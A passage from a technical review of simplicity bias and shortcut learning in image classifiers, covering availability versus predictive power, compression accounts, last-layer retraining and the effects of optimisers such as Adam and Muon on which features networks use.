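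This changes which feature a network uses by changing only the design, but it does not fully separate design from training. The gradient of each weight contains $\alpha$ as a factor, so changing $\alpha$ also changes how fast the weights move, although Teney and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as having no side effects on optimisation.

### Predictive power and availability

A band of uniform colour may also be easy to use for reasons unrelated to the shape of the function, since it covers many pixels and looks the same everywhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied a feature's predictive power and its availability separately.

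Each example is built from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. The sign of each number predicts the label with a chosen accuracy, called its predictive power. Each number is multiplied by its own factor and placed along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the two resulting vectors are added. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more accurate.

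To measure which feature a trained network used, they tested it on a grid of $n=900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

If the prediction $\hat y_i$ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, a network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Some use of the shortcut is justified because two imperfect features together can predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the best possible classifier's score from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias. In one of their settings, the core feature was 90% accurate, the shortcut was 85% accurate, and their correlation within each class was 0.6. The best classifier in that setting gives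 the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut.

When both features were 90% accurate, networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less accurate. With an 85% accurate shortcut whose availability factor was 64 times that of the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew with the number of layers. Networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks without an activation function, which can compute only linear functions. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias.

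These results show that the architecture matters, but they make it harder to say which function is simplest. Both features in these experiments are linear, so counting linear pieces cannot explain the preference. The complexity of random functions cannot explain the effect of depth either, because Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks stay equally simple at any depth. A definition of simplicity that covers these cases must consider how large each feature is in the input.

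Size had the same effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less accurately. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive power justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised their accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

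In less controlled data, availability and predictivity are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. A high measured availability may therefore partly reflect how predictive the shortcut is.

### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the bias. A very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves approximately like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the formula for that similarity, and it depends on the network's architecture. Kernel regression builds its predictions from basic patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions.

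The researchers changed the scale of one feature slightly, compared the resulting prediction function with the original, and measured the sensitivity $\zeta_i$, a derivative of the match between the two functions with respect to the scale of feature $i$. For a ReLU network, the first eight derivatives are the same for both features. The ninth gives

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8}{\lVert A\mu\rVert^{18}}\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)$$

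Here $a_i$ is the availability factor, $\mu_i$ rises with predictive power, and $\lVert A\mu\rVert^2=a_1^2\mu_1^2+a_2^2\mu_2^2$. Only the last bracket can change sign, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Accuracies of 85% and 90% correspond to $\mu$ values of 1.04 and 1.28, so the network would be more sensitive to the less accurate feature if that feature were more than 1.24 times as available as the other.

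The formula gives the direction of the bias, but not its size in a trained network. Because the first difference appears in the ninth derivative, a small change of scale affects the two features almost equally. The derivation also assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Hermann and colleagues claim that the bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, which is a stronger conclusion than the derivation supports.

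For linear networks, they prove that the difference is always zero. This result is weaker than it sounds because, under their approximations, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction. Rescaling a feature therefore changes the size of the prediction but not its shape, and the match is always perfect. The prediction itself is proportional to $a_1^2\mu_1z_1+a_2^2\mu_2z_2$, which still gives more weight to the more available feature. In the experiments, the classes overlap, so there is a single best linear boundary, and a network can reach it whatever the scale of the features. This, rather than the single eigenfunction, is probably why the linear networks had little bias.

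### Simplicity as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity and predictive power in the same unit, the bit. Imagine that two people have the same set of pictures, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other. She can send a rule first, and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to get every label right. The total cost of a rule $p$ is

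$$J(p)=L(p)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule. A label to which the rule gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gives 99% costs about 0.014 bits. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. This is the minimum description length principle.

Part of the cost of the labels is noise that no rule can remove. If $d(p)$ is the average number of bits per label above that minimum, comparing rules means comparing $L(p)+N\,d(p)$. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of training examples $N$. A simple rule therefore wins when data are scarce, and a more accurate one can win later. Setting the totals for a simple rule $s$ and a complex rule $c$ equal gives the switching point:

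$$L_s+N^*d_s=L_c+N^*d_c\quad\Rightarrow\quad N^*=\frac{L_c-L_s}{d_s-d_c}$$

A simple rule might take 100 bits to state and a complex one 2,100. If only the simple rule makes mistakes, and correcting them takes an average of 0.2 bits per label, the complex rule gives the shorter total description beyond 10,000 examples.

More data can therefore help or harm. If the core feature is complex and accurate, a network needs enough data to learn it instead of the shortcut. But if a spurious feature is more complex and more accurate on the training data, a network trained on a lot of data will learn that feature. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes keep a network from learning unreliable cues. They also suggest that a pretrained network needs less new information to learn a complex rule, because it already contains some of what the rule requires.

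### Measuring the cost of a rule

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a trained network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly the network learns. In prequential coding, the sender transmits the labels one at a time. Before each label, both people train the same network on all the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next one. The early labels are expensive because the network still predicts badly. The total excess over the final cost per label estimates the size of the rule:

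$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-\log_2p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the network before it has seen label $i$, and $p_N$ is the final one. If the first 500 labels take an average of 0.6 more bits each to encode than they would with the final network, and later labels take no extra bits, the rule takes 300 bits. To save computing time, the researchers retrained the network only at dataset sizes that grew exponentially. They estimated the number of bits for each feature separately, using data in which they had shuffled all the other features, and included partly trained networks as less accurate rules that take fewer bits.

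The researchers tested the account on 32 by 32 pixel images of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is at least 5, and the researchers could flip a share of the labels at random. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. When a label is flipped, the colour follows the label and not the digit. A column of black and white pixels at the right edge can act as a watermark that identifies the environment. Each environment has its own set of random watermark patterns, and the researchers could make the watermark more complex by adding patterns to each set.

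In the first scenario, there was no watermark and three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour was 75% accurate and the digit was fully accurate. By the formula for $N^*$, a rule based on colour needs 0.81 bits per label, so every 1,000 bits of extra complexity in the digit rule delays the switch by about 1,230 examples. In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and 15% of the labels were flipped. A rule based on the digit was therefore 85% accurate and needed 0.61 bits per label. The watermark and colour together predicted the label perfectly, but a network had to learn 100 patterns to use them.

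Marty and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on datasets of many sizes. They located the actual switch at the size where shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Networks switched from using colour to using the digit in the first scenario, and from the digit to the watermark in the second. In the second scenario, the preference for simplicity delayed the use of a spurious feature, so it does not always favour the shortcut.

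The researchers then varied the accuracy of the features and the number of watermark patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and measured switching points were close, with a correlation of 0.976. A more accurate colour cue delayed the switch to the digit, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch to the watermark, as the formula predicts. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for complexity, which contradicts both the text and the formula. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares only rules that use one kind of feature at a time. The evidence comes from small networks and a single family of images.

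Hidayat's silhouettes on photographs fit the same account, since networks gave up a fully reliable background once using it meant remembering many photographs.

### Applying the formula to the combined images

In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit predicts every label, so the excess loss of the digit rule is close to zero, and using the photograph cannot lower it. The denominator of $N^*$ is then zero or negative, so there is no switching point, and no amount of data would favor using the photograph. The account therefore explains extreme simplicity bias without assuming that anything goes wrong in training.

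When the digit and photograph conflict in a few images, the preferred rule changes from the digit to the photograph as the training set grows. Using the digit alone leaves a loss of 0.08 bits per label at 99% agreement and 0.29 bits at 95%. If the photograph rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, it saves more bits than it adds after about 12,400 images at 99% agreement and 3,500 at 95%. The formula is also compatible with the opposite results that Kirichenko et al. and Vasudeva et al. reported at 95% agreement, because the number of bits needed to state the photograph rule can differ between networks and training sets.

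Shah and colleagues' test with a noisy linear coordinate is harder to explain with the compression account. Neither they nor Marty and colleagues apply the compression formula to it, but it can be applied as follows. The noisy coordinate carries no information in about 10% of the examples, so each of those labels takes one bit to encode. That makes 4,000 bits over 40,000 training examples. A rule based on one of the 7-slabs would need none of these bits, yet the networks did not switch to it. The compression account therefore holds only if the slab rule takes over 4,000 bits more to state than the linear rule.

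Written out by hand, the slab rule is only slightly longer than the linear rule. Both rules need 50 numbers to specify a direction in 50-dimensional space. The linear rule also needs one cut-off, and the slab rule needs six. At 10 bits per number, the linear rule takes 510 bits and the slab rule takes 560. With this gap of 50 bits, $N^*$ is 500 examples. Memorising the exceptions, as the networks largely did, saves no bits either, because the model then needs at least as many bits to store their labels.

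The prequential code length could be much higher than 560 bits, since it depends on how many examples a network needs to learn a slab. If a network were still guessing after 5,000 examples of slab data, its code length would already be about 5,000 bits. A learning curve for networks trained on the slabs alone would show whether the gap exceeds 4,000 bits. If it does not, these networks were not choosing the rule with the shortest prequential code.

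### Whether gradient descent respects the odds

One objection is that training does not draw weights at random. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point, and it might regularly end at functions that random draws almost never produce, or miss functions that they produce often. The argument from random weights to trained networks depends on an informal assumption by Valle Pérez and colleagues that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that give no training errors.

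Some evidence directly supports the assumption. Mingard and colleagues' predictions matched SGD on the seven-input functions, and they cite an earlier comparison that found approximate agreement on several datasets and architectures. Teney and colleagues report that if the architecture favours simple solutions, gradient descent does not lead to a complex one even when it starts from weights that compute a complex function. That finding favours this view over the one based on what a network learns first, although the starting point made some difference in Shah and colleagues' test with slabs.

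Other evidence separates the two explanations less well than it appears to. When Mingard and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the random weights, they changed the relative probabilities of functions, but they also made the starting weights larger, which can by itself reduce the advantage of the feature that grows fastest. The compression experiments have a similar limitation. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's complexity by training a network with gradient descent, so a feature counts as simple if that network learns it from few examples. Their formula can predict which feature a network will use, but a high complexity estimate might come from the architecture or from gradient descent.

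The researchers who study random weights do not claim to have ruled out a role for training. Mingard and colleagues write that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and Teney and colleagues point out that gradient descent can reach complex functions even if they occupy little of the weight space. The experiment of Chiang and colleagues suggests a way to separate the effect of training from the bias already present in random weights. One could collect networks that fit the combined images without using gradients, then shuffle the digits. If those networks also scored 50%, the course of training could not be the reason they rely on the digits.

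## The view that the complex feature is learned but not used

According to the third explanation of simplicity bias, training still produces units that respond differently to cars and trucks, even in a network that answers by the digit alone, but the last layer gives them too little weight to affect the answer. If this is right, the bias would be easy to repair by retraining only the last layer, which could not help if the units did not exist.

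### Two networks with the same answers

The last layer of an image network computes each score as a weighted sum of the activations below it. Write $h(x)$ for the activations that image $x$ produces and $w$ for the weights, so that the score is $w\cdot h(x)$. The part of the network that computes $h(x)$ is the feature extractor. Let $a$ be +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and let $b$ be +1 for a truck and −1 for an automobile. Two very different networks can then agree on every image:

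| Network | Activations | Last-layer weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(a, b)$ | $(10, 0)$ | $10a$ |
| B | $(a, a)$ | $(5, 5)$ | $10a$ |

Shuffling one half, blanking it, or setting the halves in conflict has the same effect on both networks, because these tests measure only the score. But changing the weights to $(0, 10)$ makes network A a perfect vehicle classifier, while no choice of weights does this for network B. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to examine the activations, usually with a linear probe.

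### Retraining with the shortcut broken

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the probe into a repair method called deep feature reweighting. They first train a network as usual on data that contains the shortcut. Then they discard the last layer, record the activations for a separate set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and fit a new last layer to those activations by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which helps drop the units that respond only to the shortcut.

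For their dominoes, they set aside 20% of the training images and made every combination of top and bottom equally common in that set. The network was a ResNet-20 trained from random weights. When the top digit had agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, the new last layer classified the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. This held whether the bottom half showed sevens and nines, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks.

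When the digit was fully reliable, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still separated sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it was much less accurate on cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the complex feature can be decoded accurately if the shortcut is less than fully reliable, or if the gap in complexity is smaller than the one between digits and photographs. This excludes MNIST-CIFAR with a fully reliable digit, the dataset on which Shah and colleagues reported extreme simplicity bias.

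They traced the effect of reliability in more detail on coloured digits. The task has five classes, each made up of two digits, and each class has its own colour in a chosen share of the training images. These are the accuracies on the worst group for a small convolutional network:

| Training images with their class's colour | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
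| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The same network reached 94.5% when colour and class were unrelated. As the correlation between them rose from 80% to 95%, the original network's accuracy fell by 44 points, but its accuracy after retraining fell by only two, so the last layer caused almost all of the drop in this range. At 100%, retraining recovered most of the accuracy but still left it 17 points short, so the extractor had also become worse at representing digits.

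### What a probe has to beat

A probe can beat chance even if the network never learned the feature. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of the pixels, from which a probe can often recover some information about whether the vehicle is a car or a truck. In a convolutional network, the same filters also run over both halves of the image, so filters trained to detect pen strokes respond to the edges of a truck too. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a baseline from a network that was never trained on a task where the feature was useful.

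Kirichenko and colleagues report a baseline in an appendix. They trained networks on the top half alone, the zeros and ones, and then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom half of complete dominoes. Accuracy was 92.5% on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks.

On car against truck, a probe has to beat a baseline of 61.4%, not 50%. After training with a fully reliable digit, decoded accuracy was only comparable to the baseline on vehicles and clothing. The probe clearly beat it only on sevens and nines, with 99% against about 92%. The high decoded accuracy on clothing is therefore poor evidence that the network had learned about clothing, and the result on vehicles gives no sign that it had learned about vehicles. With 99% or 95% agreement, the probe beat the baseline on all three kinds of domino.

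Vasudeva and colleagues got 71.04% accuracy by retraining the last layer of their SGD networks. That is 21 points above chance but only about ten above the 61.4% baseline, although the right baseline for their networks may be somewhat different.

A published figure for an untrained network on cars and trucks is harder to find, but it would probably be lower than the figure for a network trained on digits. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov observed that a probe for the photograph improved quickly at the start of training on combined images. They suggest that even features learned from digits suit photographs better than random features do.

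A probe might also succeed because it learns the feature from its own training data. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1% of the CelebA training pictures show blond men. The researchers retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, compared with 93.1% and 88.3% when they retrained only the last layer. The balanced set was too small to learn the task from, so the extractor must have supplied much of what the new last layer used.

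Where the extractor got it is another matter. The networks had trained on ImageNet first, and a further comparison separates the two stages. Each figure is the accuracy on the worst group after retraining the last layer:

| Training of the extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

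On Waterbirds, the network had most of its ability to recognise birds before it saw the dataset, and training on fewer than 5,000 pictures added about four points. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that networks learn a complex feature while a shortcut is available. CelebA is better evidence, since networks that started from random weights did nearly as well as pretrained ones. But gender in CelebA is only a partly reliable shortcut, so the result doesn't show whether networks learn the complex feature when the shortcut never fails.

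### Ten digits with ten kinds of photograph

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues measured how much of the complex feature a network fails to learn and how much it learns but doesn't use. They paired each of the ten digits with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so either half of an image was enough to determine its label. Unlike Shah and colleagues, they gave each half its own feature extractor, a ResNet-18 with 512 outputs. A single last layer received all 1,024 outputs.

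This design allows a cleaner test than blanking part of the image. To see what the network could do with the photograph alone, they replaced the 512 digit activations with their average over all digits, and they did the same to the photograph activations to test the digit alone. The average vector carries no information about the class of the image, and no extractor has to process a strange input such as a black square. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the networks below started from random weights, and the rows marked "new last layer" keep the extractors fixed:

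| Training | Digit alone | Photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, combined images | 97.44% | 51.92% |
| Whole network, digits shuffled | 9.77% | 88.52% |
| Whole network, photographs shuffled | 94.84% | 10.02% |
| New last layer, combined images | 97.06% | 52.73% |
| New last layer, digits shuffled | 10.15% | 65.10% |

The second row gives the ceiling, which is the 88.52% of photographs that this architecture learned to classify without a useful digit. After ordinary training on combined images, the network's accuracy was 51.92%. When Addepalli and colleagues fitted a new last layer with the digits shuffled, so that only the photographs could help, accuracy rose to 65.10%. A better last layer could therefore recover 13.2 of the 36.6 points between 51.92% and 88.52%. The larger share, 23.4 points, came from information missing from the extractor's output, at least in a form that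 a linear layer could use, so both accounts are partly right here.

Even the 65.10% may overstate what training taught the extractor about photographs, because the comparison doesn't include a last layer fitted to an untrained extractor. Judging by the 51.92%, the original last layer also did not ignore the photograph, a milder result than in the 2020 experiment. One likely reason is that the digit and the photograph had separate extractors, so the digit could reduce the error signal reaching the photograph's extractor but could not take over any of its units.

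The fourth row shows why deep feature reweighting needs special data. When the researchers fitted a new last layer to the original combined images, the new layer relied on the digit almost as heavily as the old one.

### Many copies of the simple feature

Gradient descent on a linear layer tends towards the largest margin, which should favour using every helpful activation. Addepalli and colleagues argue that the network neglects the complex feature because of how many units represent each feature. They trained a small network to tell ones from fives on coloured backgrounds, where colour predicted the label less well than shape. Of the 32 units below the output, 26 were more than 90% correlated with colour, and only four were that strongly correlated with shape.

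Suppose a simple feature $x_1$ and a complex feature $x_2$ have the same size and predict the label equally well. The largest-margin classifier gives them equal weight. If the extractor outputs $d$ copies of $x_1$ and one of $x_2$, the largest-margin classifier gives each of the $d+1$ activations the same weight:

$$w=\Big(\tfrac{2}{d+1},\,\dots,\,\tfrac{2}{d+1}\Big)$$

The copies together therefore count $d$ times as much as $x_2$. An input with $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=+1$ scores −1.33 with five copies and zero with one. Making $d$ copies of a feature has the same effect on this classifier as multiplying the feature by $\sqrt d$, so replication makes the simple feature more available inside the network.

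Their remedy, the feature reconstruction regulariser, requires that another function be able to recover the activations from the logits. Let $W$ be the weights of the last layer and $T_\phi$ a second, trainable function, in the simplest case a linear one. The new last layer minimises

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\,\big\lVert h(x)-T_\phi\big(W^{\top}h(x)\big)\big\rVert_p$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the combined images, the norm is the largest error on any single activation. Logits that depended only on the digit would reveal the class, and so the typical activations for that class, but not how one truck differs from another. To reconstruct those differences, the logits have to carry more information from the photograph. Because only the largest error counts, 26 copies of a feature matter no more than one. In the example with $d$ copies, Addepalli and colleagues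 prove that this penalty restores equal weight to the two features.

The method doesn't need images in which the shortcut fails. On the ten-class data, it raised accuracy on the photograph alone from 51.92% to 59.13% by changing only the last layer. A different penalty, which pushed the last layer's weight vectors to be independent, gave 52.87%. The researchers then froze the new last layer and trained the extractors under the same combined loss, which raised accuracy to 68.12%. Training all the layers together in this second stage gave only 62.13%. They had expected this kind of problem, because an extractor's output is easy to reconstruct if it contains only copies of the digit.

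After both stages, a last layer fitted with shuffled digits reached 77.35% on photographs, up from 65.10%. The second stage had therefore improved the extractor, which would have been impossible if the feature had been fully learned from the start. On the coloured digits, where the researchers changed only the last layer, accuracy with random colours rose less, from 59.1% to 64.9%. The count of copies also comes from the small coloured-digit network, so replication is a plausible explanation for the ten-class result, but there is no direct evidence for it from that experiment.

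### Separate units for separate features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied when a network learns the complex feature and which units hold it. Their examples are lists of +1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of one group of entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of a smaller group and equals the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. Flipping any one entry flips the product, so knowing only some of a group's entries doesn't help predict its product, and larger groups are much harder to learn. In a typical experiment, the core feature has ten entries, the spurious one has four, and $\lambda$ is 0.9.

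A network with 100 hidden units first learned the spurious feature and then, more slowly, the core feature. Simpler and more reliable spurious features caused longer delays, and even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. An idealised calculation shows where the delay comes from. Suppose one part of the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, so that it assigns probability $\lambda$ to the label the feature indicates. The error signal is then $1-\lambda$ on examples where the feature is right and $\lambda$ on those where it is wrong. The average signal left for the core feature is

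$$\lambda(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\lambda=2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

Without a spurious feature, the learning signal would be ½, so the spurious feature multiplies the speed of learning by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This factor is 0.36 at 90% agreement, 0.19 at 95%, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. Below 100%, half of the remaining signal comes from the few conflicting examples. This helps explain why the reliability of the shortcut matters so much to a probe's results. With unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%.

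Qiu and colleagues also tracked the weights of individual hidden units. Some units gradually developed large weights on the core entries. Others came to depend on the spurious entries and did not switch, so a small network might run out of units for the core feature. For images, including dominoes of digits and vehicles, the researchers fitted a separate last layer for each feature and found that few units had large weights in both. They did not prove that the two groups of units must stay separate. In the artificial data, the features also occupy different entries, which makes separation easier than it may be in photographs.

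This division of labour explains how a new last layer can work, since it can turn down one group of units and turn up the other. It also helps to explain why the old one needs correcting. Let the core units contribute $\gamma_c$ to the score of the correct label, and let the spurious units add $\gamma_s$ when they are right and subtract it when they are wrong. The loss is

$$-\lambda\ln\sigma(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\ln\sigma(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

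where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. For $\lambda=0.9$, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is 2.20 when the core units contribute nothing. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls to 1.10 and stays there. Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero, but by their own formula only its share of the total score does. On balanced data, where $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best value is exactly zero.

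The spurious units thus keep some influence as long as it lowers the training loss. They determine the answer only while $\gamma_s$ exceeds $\gamma_c$, which fits the finding that retraining the last layer helped most early in training. When $\lambda$ was about 0.6, however, the spurious feature faded from the network as the network learned the core feature.

### Absent, or too faint to use

Tsoy and Konstantinov claim that networks forget complex features, which seems to contradict the claim that networks learn these features but don't use them. Like Addepalli and colleagues, they paired ten digits with ten kinds of photograph. Their probe for the photograph peaked at about 45% accuracy, compared with 65.10% for Addepalli and colleagues, although both groups used ResNet-18 and could reach nearly 90% on photographs alone. The most obvious difference is that Tsoy and Konstantinov used one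 extractor for both halves of the image. They also started from much smaller weights and had only 7,500 images for fitting the probe, so the 20-point difference has more than one possible cause.

Part of the disagreement is about when a feature counts as present. Tsoy and Konstantinov saw the late loss of accuracy that they call forgetting only when they penalised large weights in the probe. Whether such a probe can detect a faint signal depends on how the researchers scale the activations. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided all the activations by one common number, so a faint unit stayed weaker than the others. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues rescaled each unit separately to the same spread, which makes a faint unit as strong as the others. The same network can therefore appear to have lost the feature under the first scaling and kept it under the second.

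Differences in experimental conditions explain more of the disagreement. The complex feature is usually present when the shortcut fails in at least a few per cent of the training examples, or when the network learned the feature earlier from other data. Using a separate extractor for the complex half preserves part of the feature even if the shortcut never fails. Longer training gives the network time to learn the core feature when the shortcut is partly reliable, but it can bring on the late decline that Tsoy and Konstantinov observed when the shortcut is fully reliable.

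Shah and colleagues trained their networks on images in which the digit always predicted the label, and each network used one feature extractor for the whole image. In the test closest to this setup, which used a ResNet-20 trained from random weights, a new last layer distinguished cars from trucks about as well as it would have if the network had been trained only on zeros and ones.

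## How far the optimiser, the model and the length of training matter

The first two explanations of simplicity bias differ on how much the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights, should matter. If networks neglect the photograph because the weights that process it grow too slowly, an optimiser that speeds up the growth of slow weights should weaken the bias. But if they neglect it because most weight settings that fit the labels produce a network that classifies by the digit, changing the optimiser should make little difference.

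### Adam and the boundary that bends

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. Without the running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. In the single gradient step on a linear and a slab coordinate, the two pushes were 0.5 and 0.02, which sign descent would turn into steps of equal size.

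Vasudeva and colleagues compared the optimisers on points in a plane, with one cluster of negative examples and two of positive examples. In one setting, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the positive clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line through the origin separates the classes almost perfectly, using only the horizontal coordinate. The best boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the negative cluster. It lies about 0.335 from all three centres, while the vertical line is only 0.225 from the positive centres.

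A two-layer network learned the vertical line with gradient descent and a bent boundary with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for unlimited data, fixed output weights and sign descent in place of Adam. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit turns to the horizontal direction. Under sign descent, a unit that raises the score for the positive class and starts out pointing slightly upwards gets a small upward push at every step. Sign descent ignores the size of the push, so the unit moves as far upwards as it does horizontally and ends up pointing diagonally.

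The proof uses a loss with a constant slope, so the error signal never fades. Unequal growth rates are therefore enough to produce the straight boundary without gradient starvation. In this example, with 5,000 training points and more spread-out clusters, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

The difference was larger in tests with spurious features. Vasudeva and colleagues put a coloured patch in the corner of MNIST images, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and swapped the colours at test time. Networks trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and those trained with Adam scored 86%. In another test, they joined digits to images of cars and trucks, with the digit matching the vehicle 95% of the time. Both optimisers left accuracy on the worst group far below chance. But Adam's networks had learned much more about the vehicles than their answers showed, since retraining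 the last layer raised that accuracy to 84.66%, compared with 71.04% for SGD.

These results seem to conflict with the 2020 checks, in which Adam and RMSProp left the bias on synthetic data unchanged. This may be because Adam scales the update to each weight separately, which helps a feature that has its own coordinates. Shah and colleagues had rotated their data, which mixed the features across coordinates. Repeating their test without the rotation would show whether this matters.

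Adam may also lead to a different final solution. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that Adam drives a linear classifier towards the largest margin for a given size of its largest weight, whereas gradient descent drives it towards the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights. In the cow-and-camel example with a faint outline signal, Adam would give the two measurements equal weight, so greenness would contribute 100 times as much to the score as the outline, instead of 10,000 times as much under gradient descent. Changing the optimiser can therefore change which solution counts as simplest, as well as the order in which features grow.

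The flatness of the loss around the final weights is a less promising explanation. Vasudeva and colleagues review earlier work in which SGD ended in flatter regions than Adam, and flatness did not reliably predict accuracy under distribution shift. Flatness alone therefore gives little reason to expect a weaker simplicity bias from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat regions.

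### Muon and equal learning rates for every direction

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the relative speeds more thoroughly. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and sets all the strengths to one:

$$G=USV^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^{\top}$$

With Muon, a pattern with a strength of 0.01 changes the weights as much as a pattern with a strength of 1. Rotating the data does not affect this, so the objection about Shah and colleagues' rotated coordinates would not apply to Muon.

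The effect is easiest to calculate in a two-layer network without activation functions. Let $\theta$ be how strongly the network uses a feature and $\lambda$ its target value. Gradient descent and a simplified Muon, without momentum or random batches, follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(\lambda-\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt{\theta}\,\,\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta)$$

Suppose one feature has a target of 1, another has a target of 0.25, and both start at 0.0001. Gradient descent brings the strong feature halfway to its target at time 9.2, when the weak one is still at 0.001. The weak feature gets halfway at time 31.3. With the simplified Muon, the two grow together until the weak one reaches its target at time 0.98, and the strong one follows at 1.98. (The two time scales are not comparable, but the order of learning is.)

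Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, tested Muon on images that joined digits to cars and trucks, with the digit and vehicle agreeing in 95% of them. Throughout training, a ResNet-34 had higher accuracy on the worst group with Muon than with SGD. Muon was also ahead of Adam early on, but the two finished about level. Retraining the last layer gave much higher accuracy after Muon or Adam than after SGD. The researchers chose each optimiser's settings by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set, which requires data in which the digit and vehicle conflict. The results therefore show what each optimiser can achieve when the shortcut is already known.

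Muon's advantage over SGD depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit. Either the pixel or the handwriting was enough to predict the label. At test time, they gave each digit another digit's pixel. A convolutional network trained with SGD mostly followed the handwriting, while one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. With a brighter pixel, the ranking reversed and Muon gave better accuracy on the handwriting. These comparisons use each network's best point in training, which can't be identified without clean test images.

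Reading a single pixel is a simpler rule than recognising handwriting, but SGD did not favour it when the pixel was faint. This supports the view that gradient descent favours the feature that grows fastest. How fast a feature grows depends on its availability as well as on the complexity of the rule. The result also means that Muon can increase the use of a shortcut that SGD would have learned late.

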